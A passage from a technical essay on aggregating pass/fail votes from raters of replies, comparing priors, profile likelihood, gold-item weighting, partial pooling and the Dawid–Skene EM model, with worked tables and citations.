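Unlike the uniform prior, Beta(2, 1) has a density that rises with *p* and allows worse-than-chance panels. If we remove the part of the prior below one half and rescale the rest, the ratios become 20.7 for 3–0 and 96 for 30–15, and the larger panel is ahead again. The reversal therefore comes from the weight below one half, not from the rising density.

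Profile likelihood can produce the same reversal. If *p* may go as low as 0.47 instead of 0.5, the ratios are 6.7 for 3–0 and 5.6 for 30–15. The following table gives the likelihood ratios for all four votes:

| Method | 10–0 | 56–44 | 3–0 | 30–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, *p* at least 0.5 | 1,024 | 2.06 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Profile, *p* at least 0.4 | 165 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Average, uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 2,047 | 7.6 | 15 | 76 |
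| Average, Beta(2, 1) | 11 | 1.27 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Average, Beta(2, 1) cut off below 0.5 | 3,465 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 96 |

All five rows rank 10–0 above 56–44. They differ in how they order 3–0 and 30–15, and in this table that order varies with the lower limit on *p*, not with whether the method maximises or averages.

However, a lower limit on *p* can only exclude a value or allow it without penalty. If *p* may be as low as 0.4, any majority of 60% or less has a profile ratio of exactly 1, because some permitted value of *p* explains the vote equally well if the majority is wrong. A vote of 5,600 to 4,400 would then give no evidence about which side is right. A prior can make panels with *p* below 0.5 improbable without ruling them out.

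### Why extra votes can stop adding evidence

With a Beta(2, 1) prior, a 2–1 vote has a ratio of 1.5, a 30–15 vote 1.94 and a 3,000–1,500 vote 1.999. The ratio approaches 2 but never reaches it. One unopposed pass has a ratio of 2, so it is stronger evidence than the vote of any panel that splits two to one.

This happens because a very large panel pins down its own pass rate. If two thirds of the raters pass the reply, only two explanations remain. Either the reply is good and the raters are right two thirds of the time, or it is bad and they are right one third of the time. Further votes fit both explanations equally well. The ratio therefore settles at the prior density of one reliability divided by the prior density of the other. For a share of passes *f*, this is

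$$\frac{g(f)}{g(1-f)}=\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{a-b}\quad\text{for a Beta}(a,b)\text{ prior}$$

The product formula gives the same limit, since $\Gamma(a+n)/\Gamma(b+n)$ is close to $n^{a-b}$ when *n* is large. A uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 assigns zero density to a reliability of one third, so the ratio grows without bound as long as the majority's share stays constant. The same is true under profile likelihood restricted to that range.

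A prior can allow for worse-than-chance panels and still favour the 30–15 vote over the 3–0 vote. Beta(7, 3) places about 9% of its weight below one half, and its ratios are 9.8 for 30–15 and 8.4 for 3–0. For a two-to-one split, the ratio approaches 2⁴, or 16, as the number of raters grows.

Whether the evidence should level off depends on how often most raters get an item wrong for a shared reason, such as a popular misconception or a trick in the question. Suppose that half of the replies are good and that, when a very large panel splits two to one, the majority is right 19 times in 20. The likelihood ratio for such a split is then 19, and adding another thousand raters who split the same way will not raise it. Using a prior that excludes worse-than-chance panels amounts to assuming that shared errors never mislead most raters on any item. That seems too strong for most real panels, although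 Beta(2, 1) probably gives worse-than-chance panels too much weight when the raters have any training.

### Whether likelihoods alone can settle it

Likelihoodists have their own reason to be uneasy about both methods. Their central principle is that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, which is part of what Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965. The law applies to *simple* hypotheses, which give the data a definite probability. "The reply is good" is a *composite* hypothesis when *p* is unknown, because the probability of the votes also depends on *p*.

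Richard Royall, whose 1997 book *Statistical Evidence* developed the law into a general approach, held that the law does not apply to composite hypotheses. In one of his examples, a new treatment worked for 9 of 17 patients, while the standard treatment was thought to work for about 20%. If asked whether the new treatment's success rate is above 0.2, Royall would compare specific rates above 0.2 with specific rates below it, one pair at a time.

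Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, objects that the choice of pairs is subjective and that even a long list of comparisons may leave the original question open. He compares the best-fitting rate on each side of 0.2 and gets a ratio of 91 in favour of the new treatment. (Averaging uniformly over the rates on each side would give about 274. As with the 10–0 vote, averaging costs the losing hypothesis more.)

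Zhang's argument starts from two axioms. First, if every version of one hypothesis fits the data better than every version of another, the data support the first. Second, if the data support a specific claim over a rival, they also support each of that claim's implications over the same rival. "The reply is good and *p* is two thirds" fits the 30–15 vote better than any version of "the reply is bad" with *p* at least one half. The vote therefore supports "the reply is good" over "the reply is bad" with *p* at least one half.

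A Bayesian would object to the second axiom because it judges a hypothesis by its best-fitting version, however implausible that version was beforehand. After a 10–0 vote, "the reply is good" is judged by how well it fits the vote if the raters are perfect, even if nobody would have believed they were.

For a panel, though, both approaches favour the same verdict. At every reliability above one half, the votes are more probable if the majority is right, so any prior on that range also favours the majority, provided the prior is the same for good and bad replies. The approaches differ on how strong the evidence is. Zhang calls the ratio of the two maxima a natural measure of strength, but acknowledges that this choice does not follow from the axioms. Any ranking of one vote above another depends on this measure.

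Royall was more willing to maximise over a nuisance parameter than over composite hypotheses in general. Zhang cites him and Jeffrey Blume, another likelihoodist, for the view that profile likelihood is a workable general approach to nuisance parameters. In the lecture notes *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) still lists nuisance parameters as a significant problem for Royall's approach.

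Evans also reports a complaint that Royall's benchmarks are arbitrary. Royall treats a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong, and explains the scale with draws from an urn. Drawing three white balls in a row is 8 times as probable if all the balls in the urn are white as if only half are. The profile ratio for a 3–0 vote is the same calculation, with perfect raters replacing the all-white urn and coin-tossing raters replacing the half-white urn. On Royall's scale, the 30–15 vote is strong evidence under the uniform prior, fairly strong under profile likelihood and weak under Beta(2, 1).

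Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999) give the standard defence of averaging in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*. They object that statisticians treat integration as an incidental by-product of Bayesian analysis, and argue that integrated likelihood deserves study in its own right, especially with default priors meant to carry little information. With such a prior, someone could average over *p* without claiming that the prior describes anyone's beliefs.

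The panels show why averaging can be attractive. Profile likelihood chooses *p* after seeing the votes, with no penalty for the added flexibility. If each rater has a separate reliability, a single vote is enough for it to estimate that a rater is perfect. It also chooses a different *p* for each hypothesis, so multiplying the prior odds by 1,024 after a 10–0 vote amounts to assuming that the raters are perfect when the reply is good and guess at random when it is bad. Averaging avoids this by using the same prior on *p* for both hypotheses.

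Default priors have risks too. Suppose the raters are tossing coins, so their votes carry no information about the reply. Zhang shows that when the true value lies on the boundary between two hypotheses, the ratio of maxima keeps fluctuating however much data arrives. For a large panel of coin-tossers, his formula implies that the profile ratio in favour of the majority reaches 8 about 4% of the time. The averaged ratio reaches 8 about 22% of the time with the uniform prior from 1/2 to 1, but stays close to 1 with Beta(2, 1). The uniform prior gives very little weight to reliabilities near one half, even though it looks neutral, so averaging over it overstates the evidence from a large panel of coin-tossers.

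Zhang's main objection to averaging is that the choice of prior can be arbitrary, in which case the ratio may not summarise the evidence objectively. The usual reply is *sensitivity analysis*, which means repeating the calculation with a range of reasonable priors and checking which conclusions still hold.

The ranking of 10–0 above 56–44 is robust. It holds in every row of the table, and a Beta prior with a mean of 0.6 reverses it only if the prior is equivalent to more than about 450 earlier ratings. The ranking of 3–0 and 30–15 is fragile. With a prior mean of two thirds, Beta(4, 2) still puts the small panel ahead, by 5.0 to 3.5, but Beta(6, 3), which is equivalent to only nine earlier ratings, puts the large one narrowly ahead, by 5.7 to 5.6. Profile likelihood is no more robust here, since lowering the limit on *p* from 0.5 to 0.47 also changes the order.

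Sensitivity analysis still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which priors are reasonable. If every prior between 1/2 and 1 counts as reasonable, the likelihood ratio for any majority can be anything above 1. Narrowing the range requires information about the raters beyond this one vote, most obviously how often they have been right before.

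## Weighting raters by their track record

We can learn which raters to trust from their answers on *gold items*, which have known correct answers, but not from the votes on a single reply. Suppose a rater got *c* gold items right and *w* wrong, and now votes on a new reply of about the same difficulty. We need to decide how much that vote should count.

The record has likelihood $p^c(1-p)^w$, which is highest at $p=c/(c+w)$. Treating this estimate as the true reliability gives the *plug-in weight*, the log-odds of the estimate:

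$$\ln\frac{c}{w}$$

A Bayesian starts with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, and the record turns it into Beta(*a* + *c*, *b* + *w*). With a separate prior for each rater, only the mean of this distribution matters for a single new vote, and the log-odds of the mean is the *Bayesian weight*:

$$\ln\frac{a+c}{b+w}$$

This weight is exact for one new vote, but not when the same rater judges the same reply twice, as when a developer samples a language model repeatedly. With a Beta(2, 1) prior and a record of three correct votes out of three, one vote multiplies the odds by 5. Two agreeing votes with independent errors multiply them by 15 rather than 25, because both votes depend on the same uncertain *p*.

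The choice between plug-in and Bayesian weights hardly matters when a rater has a long record. A rater who got 450 out of 500 right has a plug-in weight of 2.20 and, with a Beta(2, 1) prior, a Bayesian weight of 2.18.

### Three out of three against forty-five out of fifty

Rater A has judged three gold items and got them all right. Raters B and C have each got 45 out of 50 right. B and C pass a new reply, and A fails it.

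B and C each have a plug-in weight of ln 9, for a total of 4.39. A's weight is ln(3/0), which is infinite, so A outweighs them. A would also outweigh a thousand raters with records like B's, even if A had rated only one gold item, correctly. If a second rater with a perfect record disagreed with A, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the rule would give no answer.

With a Beta(2, 1) prior, A's weight is ln 5, or 1.61. B and C each have a weight of ln(47/6), for a total of 4.12. At even prior odds, the reply has a 92% probability of being good, so the Beta prior has reversed the verdict. A would need to get 60 out of 60 right to outweigh B and C.

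The reversal doesn't depend on this particular prior. If *a* stays at 2, A wins only when *b* is below about 0.06, and a prior with *b* = 0.06 implies that four in five raters have a reliability above 0.99.

Profile likelihood also avoids the infinite weight, without needing a prior. It refits each rater's reliability under each hypothesis, using the gold items and the new vote together. If A is right about the reply, A has been right on four items out of four, and the best fit is *p* = 1. If A is wrong, A has been right on three out of four, and the best fit is 3/4. The likelihood ratio is 256/27, which gives A a weight of 2.25, compared with 4.23 for B and C together. The plug-in weight is infinite because it treats an estimate from three items as a known fact.

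When there are few gold items, some rater will often get a perfect score by luck. If five raters all have reliability 0.7 and each judges three gold items, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 88%. With ten items it is 13%, and with twenty it is 0.4%.

### Smoothing as a hidden prior

Programmers often avoid infinite weights by adding a small number to both counts, a practice known as *smoothing*. Adding one to each count is the same as using a Beta(1, 1) prior, and adding a half is the same as using Beta(1/2, 1/2). Another common fix is to cap the estimate, say at 0.99. A cap removes the infinity but may leave the verdict as it was:

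| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | infinite | 4.39 |
| Plug-in, capped at 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.39 |
| Profile likelihood | 2.25 | 4.23 |
| Add a half to each count | 1.95 | 4.23 |
| Add one to each count | 1.39 | 4.07 |
| Beta(2, 1) prior | 1.61 | 4.12 |

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe an R package called rater, whose default prior acts like eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct, for each true category. With two categories, that is Beta(4.8, 3.2). They compare it with the prior suggested in the user's guide for Stan, the statistical language that the package uses. With two categories, Stan's prior is Beta(5, 1). A rater with no record has a weight of 0.41 under the package's prior and 1.61 under Stan's, so one untested rater under Stan's prior counts as much as about four under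 the package's. Pullin and colleagues say they chose their values because they performed reasonably well in simulations, but they do not include the simulation results.

### Learning the prior from the pool

Other raters' records provide a less arbitrary prior. If most people recruited the same way get about 80% of gold items right, a newcomer probably will too. *Partial pooling* means estimating *a* and *b* from the whole pool and using them to set each rater's prior.

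Suppose six raters have each judged ten gold items and got 5, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10 right. The average is 8, so the prior mean *m* is 0.8. The spread of the scores determines how firm the prior should be. For *n* gold items each, and with *s* = *a* + *b*, the scores should have a variance of

$$n\,m(1-m)\left(1+\frac{n-1}{s+1}\right)$$

The factor in front of the large bracket, here 1.6, is the variance that chance alone would produce if the raters were equally good. The actual variance of the six scores is 3.2. Setting the formula equal to 3.2 gives *s* = 8, so the prior is Beta(6.4, 1.6).

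A rater's estimated reliability is then a weighted average of the rater's own score and the pool's mean:

$$\frac{a+c}{s+n}=\frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{c}{n}+\frac{s}{s+n}\cdot m$$

With *s* = 8, a record of three items gets 27% of the weight in this average, and a record of fifty gets 86%. Short records therefore shrink towards the pool's average much more than long ones:

| Record | Raw share correct | Pooled estimate | Plug-in weight | Pooled weight |
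|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | – | 1.39 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 | infinite | 1.77 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | infinite | 2.33 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

The second row may matter as much in practice as the infinite weights. After a rater gets one answer right out of three, the plug-in rule treats that rater's votes as evidence for the opposite answer, even though a rater in a pool like this one is more likely to be competent and unlucky than worse than chance.

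If the scores vary no more than luck would explain, *s* becomes infinite, everyone gets the same weight, and the rule reduces to majority voting. If the raters differ widely, *s* is small and each rater's weight depends mostly on their own record.

Six raters are too few to estimate *s* well. If the weakest had scored 7 instead of 5, the same calculation would give *s* ≈ 160 instead of 8, and the raters would be almost interchangeable. A fully Bayesian analysis handles this by putting a prior on *a* and *b* as well. Pullin and colleagues include such a model, which Paun and colleagues proposed in 2018. They describe it as a compromise between giving each rater separate error rates and treating all raters as one, and report that Paun's group found it generally improved predictions.

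Pooling also assumes that the raters can be told apart only by their records. If half are trained clinicians and half are anonymous volunteers, each group should have its own *a* and *b*. Otherwise the estimate of a new clinician's reliability shrinks towards an average that describes neither group.

### Different records on good and bad items

A rater with a record of 45 out of 50 can still have a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the gold items were good and 10 were bad, and rater B passed all 40 good ones but also 5 of the bad ones. B's *true-positive rate*, the share of good items passed, is 100%. B's *true-negative rate*, the share of bad items failed, is only 50%. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad items, B would be right 75% of the time instead of 90%.

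The remedy is to keep two records. If the rater passed $c_1$ of $n_1$ good gold items and failed $c_0$ of $n_0$ bad ones, with a Beta($a_1$, $b_1$) prior on the first rate and Beta($a_0$, $b_0$) on the second, a pass multiplies the odds that a new reply is good by

$$\frac{a_1+c_1}{a_1+b_1+n_1}\;\bigg/\;\frac{b_0+n_0-c_0}{a_0+b_0+n_0}$$

and a fail multiplies them by

$$\frac{b_1+n_1-c_1}{a_1+b_1+n_1}\;\bigg/\;\frac{a_0+c_0}{a_0+b_0+n_0}$$

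With Beta(2, 1) priors on both rates, a pass from B multiplies the odds by only 2.1, while a fail divides them by 23. With the single-number weight, both factors would have been 7.8.

This can undo most of B and C's advantage over A. Suppose C has the same record as B, and that two of A's three gold items were good and one was bad. The passes from B and C together multiply the odds by 4.5, and A's fail divides them by 3.75. The probability that the reply is good drops from 92% to 54%.

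Estimating two rates per rater also leaves less data for each. B's true-negative rate is based on ten items, so the prior matters more than a record of fifty would suggest. If the gold items were all good replies, we couldn't use them to tell which raters are too lenient. With more than two possible ratings, the same counting gives a full table of error rates for each rater, and Pullin and colleagues show that the Bayesian update still only requires adding counts.

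### How good the estimated weights are

Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, the journal version of their earlier paper, work out what weighted voting can guarantee. They assume one reliability per rater, independent errors and even prior odds. When the reliabilities are known, the panel's chance of error depends on a quantity they call the committee potential:

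$$\Phi=\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The error is provably at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, and a matching lower bound means that it is small only if Φ is large. A single excellent rater can make Φ large. The upper bound is loose for small panels. For five raters who each have reliability 0.7, it is 65%, but the true error is 16%.

The guarantees are much weaker when the reliabilities have to be estimated from gold items. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a weight of *c*/(*c* + *w*) − 1/2, which stays finite and works with as little as one gold item per rater if the panel is large and competent enough. In the example, A gets 0.5 and B and C get 0.4 each, so B and C win. But no rater can have a weight above 0.5, so this rule cannot take advantage of one outstanding rater. If one rater is perfect and two others are right slightly more than three quarters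 of the time, the two can outvote the perfect one, and they are both wrong about one time in sixteen. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, with known reliabilities, such weights raise the error rate by at most this much compared with log-odds weights.

They prove two results for plug-in weights. One is that the error approaches that of the ideal rule as the records grow, but this result requires a great many gold items to guarantee anything. With five raters of reliability 0.9, the ideal rule errs 0.9% of the time. For these raters, one reasonable choice of the theorem's settings requires more than 5,000 gold items per rater and guarantees only that the error is below 38%.

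The second result uses only the records, so a user can check it without knowing the true reliabilities. The user accepts the plug-in verdict if the records look strong enough and otherwise falls back on another rule. The probability of accepting a wrong verdict is at most the sum of $1/\sqrt{m_i}$ over the raters, where $m_i$ is the number of gold items that rater *i* has judged. For A, B and C this sum is 0.86, with two thirds of it coming from A's three items, so the guarantee is nearly worthless even though the infinite weight passes the check. A panel of five would need 10,000 gold items per rater to bring the bound down to 5%.

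These are worst-case limits, and estimated weights do far better in simulations. Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five raters with reliabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bayesian weights with a matching uniform prior had the lowest error of any estimated weights at every record length, as a matching prior guarantees on average. Plug-in weights needed about 60 gold items per rater to match the error of the crude short-record weights.

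A second simulation, which used one fixed panel with reliabilities of 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997, gave a different result. The Bayesian weights were best for very short records, but the plug-in weights overtook them at about 13 gold items. The rater who is almost never wrong should get a very large weight, and under a uniform prior that weight grows slowly as the record gets longer. The Bayesian rule is optimal on average over panels drawn from its prior, and this panel is unusual under a uniform prior.

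Berend and Kontorovich could not find a useful bound on the Bayesian rule's error and left it as an open problem. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a theorem for finding the error for any particular set of records. If each estimate equals the rater's expected reliability, the panel's expected accuracy can be calculated by treating the estimates as exact. The Bayesian means meet this condition if the prior is right. With Beta(2, 1), A's mean is 0.83 and the others' are 0.89. Any two of the three outvote the third, so the panel should be right 95% of the time. Someone who uses plug-in weights follows A alone and expects never to be wrong, but under the same prior will be right only 83% of the time.

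Bai and colleagues also give an upper bound on the accuracy lost by knowing only each rater's mean reliability. If four raters have mean reliabilities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, each known to within 0.05, the panel is right 84.5% of the time. The bound implies that learning the exact reliabilities would add at most five percentage points.

The loss is bigger when raters vary more. Suppose that each of three raters is equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.5. Without records, all three have a mean of 0.7, and a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If we knew each rater's reliability, we could be right 86% of the time. Gold items could therefore add at most eight points for this panel.

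In Bai and colleagues' numerical example, overestimating a rater's reliability usually did more damage than underestimating it. They suggest this is because raters with high weights influence more verdicts, and they recommend erring on the low side. This gives some support to shrinking the estimates for raters with short, perfect records, though it rests on one panel of four raters and an informal explanation.

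### When only the order is known

Sometimes we know which raters are more accurate but not by how much. For example, a forecasting site may publish a leaderboard without scores, and recent polls usually predict an election better than old ones. *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, assuming that raters make independent errors and are no worse than chance.

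One of their rules minimises the worst possible mistake. For each answer, it finds the set of reliabilities consistent with the ranking that most favours the rejected answer over the chosen one. In this worst case, all raters down to some point in the ranking are always almost perfect, and all those below it guess at random. The rule can therefore be applied by counting votes in order, starting with the most accurate rater. It compares the largest lead "pass" ever has over "fail" with the largest lead "fail" ever has over "pass", and chooses the answer with the larger lead.

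Suppose the two best raters out of five fail a reply and the other three pass it. "Fail" leads by two after the second rater, and "pass" never leads by more than one, so the reply fails. That verdict is right for the earlier panel with two raters at 0.9 and three at 0.6, but it would be wrong if all five reliabilities were close to 0.7.

Another rule is profile likelihood with the order as a constraint. It gives "fail" a likelihood of 0.125, reached when the top two raters are perfect and the rest are guessing, and "pass" a likelihood of 0.035, reached when all five are 60% accurate. A third rule picks the answer with the higher worst-case likelihood. This is majority voting with a special way of breaking ties, so it would pass the reply.

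In a simulation of ten raters with reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, knowing the exact reliabilities gave the right answer 76.7% of the time. The largest-lead rule, which used only the order of the reliabilities, was right 76.1% of the time, the near-majority rule 74.6%, and profile likelihood 74.1%. Most of the benefit of knowing the reliabilities came from knowing their order, although exact weights can add little when the range is this narrow.

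Halpern and colleagues also tested a Bayesian rule on real data, with mixed results. When they used state polls from October 2016 to predict whether Donald Trump's vote would exceed a threshold, the Bayesian rule was right 98% of the time and the largest-lead rule 92%. In another test, they used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict whether someone would rate a type of sushi highly. They estimated the prior from the data. The Bayesian rule was right 49% of the time, about as often as a coin flip, and the largest-lead rule 65%.

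## Estimating reliability and correct answers together

Many projects have no gold items, so a developer may have thousands of graded replies without knowing which grades were correct. The only evidence about a rater's reliability is then how often that rater agrees with the others.

With three raters, this can be enough. Suppose that each has a single reliability, that their errors are independent, and that they have graded so many replies that luck no longer affects their agreement rates. Let $d_i=2p_i-1$, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of replies on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is $c_{ij}=d_i d_j$. Three raters form three pairs, and the three equations together give

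$$d_A^2=\frac{c_{AB}\;c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

If A and B agree on 74% of replies, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $d_A^2$ is 0.64, so $d_A$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same method, which requires no checked answers, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

But $d_A=-0.8$ also solves the equation. Then A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and they agree with each other exactly as often as before. We can rule this out only by assuming that raters tend to do better than chance, as with a single panel's vote.

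### The Dawid–Skene model

Real raters may be lenient or strict, and may choose between more than two ratings. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard model for this case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate errors in patient records when the patient's true response was not available. The model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each correct answer and one column for each possible rating. For pass-or-fail grading, the matrix contains just the true-positive rate, the true-negative rate and their complements.

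Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose correct category is *k*, and let $\theta_{j,k,l}$ be the probability that rater *j* gives rating *l* to such an item. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater *j* gave to item *i*, the likelihood of the whole table of ratings is

$$\prod_i\left(\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}\right)$$

The product over raters assumes conditional independence. The sum averages over the possible correct answers, but not over the confusion matrices. Maximum likelihood looks for the single set of matrices that best fits the ratings, much as profile likelihood did with one shared reliability.

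Finding that set directly is awkward because each unknown depends on the other. If we knew the correct answers, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could weigh the votes. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. Start with a rough probability for each item's correct answer, such as the share of raters who chose it.
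2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and compute every $\pi_k$ and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ from them, as if the items were gold. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use the new rates and Bayes's theorem to recompute the probability of each answer. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and a small example shows how slow it can be.

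### One round on a small table

Three raters grade five replies. The last two columns give the probability that each reply is good, first as the share of raters who passed it and then after one round of EM.

| Reply | A | B | C | Share of passes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 2/3 | 0.87 |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | 2/3 | 0.73 |
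| 4 | fail | fail | pass | 1/3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0.04 |

The shares of passes add up to 8/3, so the algorithm begins by counting 8/3 good replies and 7/3 bad ones. A passed replies 1, 2 and 3, which account for 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 7/3 of the good ones. A's true-positive rate is therefore 7/3 divided by 8/3, or 7/8. A failed replies 4 and 5, which account for 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 of the bad ones, so A's true-negative rate is 5/7. The same counting for B and C gives:

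| Rater | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3.06 | 0.18 |
| B | 5/8 | 6/7 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| C | 3/4 | 4/7 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

The estimated odds that a reply is good, before anyone looks at its votes, are 8:7. For reply 2, which A and B passed and C failed, the new odds are

$$\frac{8}{7}\times\frac{49}{16}\times\frac{35}{8}\times\frac{7}{16}=6.7$$

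which is a probability of 87%. Replies 2 and 3 both started at 2/3, but reply 2 is now ahead because a pass from B counts for more than a pass from C. B seems strict and seldom passes a bad reply, whereas C seems to pass nearly half of them.

In later rounds, the estimated probability of being good soon approaches 1 for replies 1 and 2, and approaches zero for replies 4 and 5. For reply 3, it takes about twenty rounds to pass 99%. The final estimates are that replies 1, 2 and 3 are good, replies 4 and 5 are bad, and A has never made a mistake.

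### Where maximum likelihood breaks down

Fifteen votes can't show that A is infallible. The algorithm estimated A's error rate as zero because A voted with the majority every time, and because this estimate gives a likelihood at least as high as any nearby set of rates.

The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. Suppose we start by giving the replies that B passed a 90% chance of being good and the others a 10% chance. EM then ends with B as the infallible rater and reply 3 labeled bad. Both solutions give the fifteen votes the same likelihood, about 0.00019. Each is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change to the rates increases the likelihood, so EM stops at whichever it reaches first. With other data, EM can stop at a local optimum that has a lower likelihood than another.

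Each solution also has a mirror image. If we call every good reply bad and every bad reply good, and swap the rows of all three confusion matrices to match, the likelihood doesn't change, but A is now always wrong instead of always right. With *K* categories, there are as many of these relabelled solutions as ways to order the categories, so a four-point scale has 24. The likelihood can't rule out the absurd ones, but in practice EM usually avoids them because it starts from the raters' votes.

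Another problem arises when an estimated error rate is exactly zero. If we start EM from the majority verdicts instead of the vote shares, A's estimated error rates are zero in the first round. The expectation step then assigns zero probability to any answer that contradicts A, so the next maximisation step finds no errors by A, and the estimates stay at zero permanently. *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Peng and Ihler, 2012) describes this as a trap that leaves EM at a local optimum.

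A locked-in rater can decide an answer alone. If A now fails a sixth reply, the formula gives that reply zero probability of being good, even if C and a hundred other raters pass it. B's estimated error rate on bad replies is also zero, because B failed both of the replies that the majority failed, so the formula treats any reply that B passes as good. If B passes the sixth reply and A fails it, the votes are impossible under either answer and the formula gives 0/0. The rater with a perfect record on three gold items had the same infinite weight, but here the perfect record is based on the algorithm's own estimates of the answers.

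Larger scales make zeros more common. A confusion matrix for *K* categories has *K*(*K* − 1) free entries, which is 2 for pass or fail, 12 for a four-point scale and 90 for ten categories. A rater who labelled fifty items on a ten-category scale provided, on average, less than one rating per free entry.

Dawid and Skene's own example had this problem. As Pullin and colleagues describe the data, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, which makes 315 ratings. The model has 63 free parameters to estimate from these. The Bayesian fit assigns only one patient to the fourth category. Four of the anaesthetists rated that patient once, so for each of them that single rating is almost all the evidence about one row of their matrix. Maximum likelihood tends to set one entry of such a row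 to 1 and the rest to 0. Pullin and colleagues point out that Dawid and Skene's 1979 estimates included probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

One response is to use fewer parameters. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, compare several simpler models. The simplest gives each rater one accuracy and spreads the errors evenly, but it can assign high accuracy to a rater who always picks the most common label. Another gives each rater a separate accuracy for each category. A third assumes that a rater who doesn't give the correct label picks one out of personal habit, whatever the item, and needs only *K* + 1 numbers. Simpson and Gurevych suggest full confusion matrices for up to about five categories and the habit model when there are many.

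A more complex model can predict better than a simpler one, even with little data. Pullin and colleagues fitted the anaesthetists' ratings with full matrices and again with one accuracy per rater and category, then estimated how well each model would predict the ratings of a patient left out of the data. They write that the simpler model was slightly preferred, but in their printed figures the full model does better by 11.7 units of log-likelihood, with a standard error of 3.2. This is probably because anaesthetists tend to miss by one point on the scale, which a model that spreads errors evenly can't represent.

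### What a prior on the confusion matrices repairs

The Bayesian version keeps the Dawid–Skene likelihood and adds a prior to each confusion matrix. Each row gets a Beta prior if there are two possible ratings and a Dirichlet prior if there are more. The Dirichlet prior extends the Beta to several categories and acts like a set of earlier ratings in each column.

The small table has only 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns of correct answers, so we can work out the exact posterior by going through them all. Give every true-positive and true-negative rate its own Beta(2, 1) prior, and let each reply have an even chance of being good. The results are:

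| Reply | EM, after one round | EM, at convergence | Exact posterior with Beta(2, 1) priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |

The verdicts are the same as EM's, but the confidence is far lower. The pattern in which A is always right has 31% of the posterior probability, and the pattern in which B is always right has 20%. EM has to choose between them, depending on its starting point, while the posterior includes both and splits the other half of the probability among the remaining thirty patterns. (It is also odd that EM is closer to the exact answer after one round than after a hundred.)

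The Beta(2, 1) prior also breaks the tie between mirror images, making the pattern in which A is always right 81 times as probable as the one in which A is always wrong. As with a single panel, a symmetric prior can't break the tie, and would leave all five replies at exactly 50%. A few gold items would also break it, since their answers are fixed. Liu and colleagues add that information from these items about some raters spreads to the items those raters share with others.

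It matters whether we use the whole posterior or only its most probable value. If a rater seems to have been right *c* times out of *n*, the two estimates under a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior are

$$\text{most probable value}=\frac{c+a-1}{n+a+b-2},\qquad\text{mean}=\frac{c+a}{n+a+b}$$

With a Beta(2, 1) prior, a rater who gets three out of three ratings correct has a most probable reliability of 1 and a mean reliability of 5/6. An algorithm that looks for the most probable value can therefore get stuck at a reliability of 1, even with a prior. Liu and colleagues advise setting both *a* and *b* above 1 when running EM with a Beta prior. When they used Beta(2, 1) with EM, they had to add 0.001 to both parameters to keep the calculation from failing.

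Averaging exactly over the posterior is practical for five replies but not for eight hundred, because the number of possible answer patterns then has 241 digits. Two common approximations address different problems.

#### Sampling

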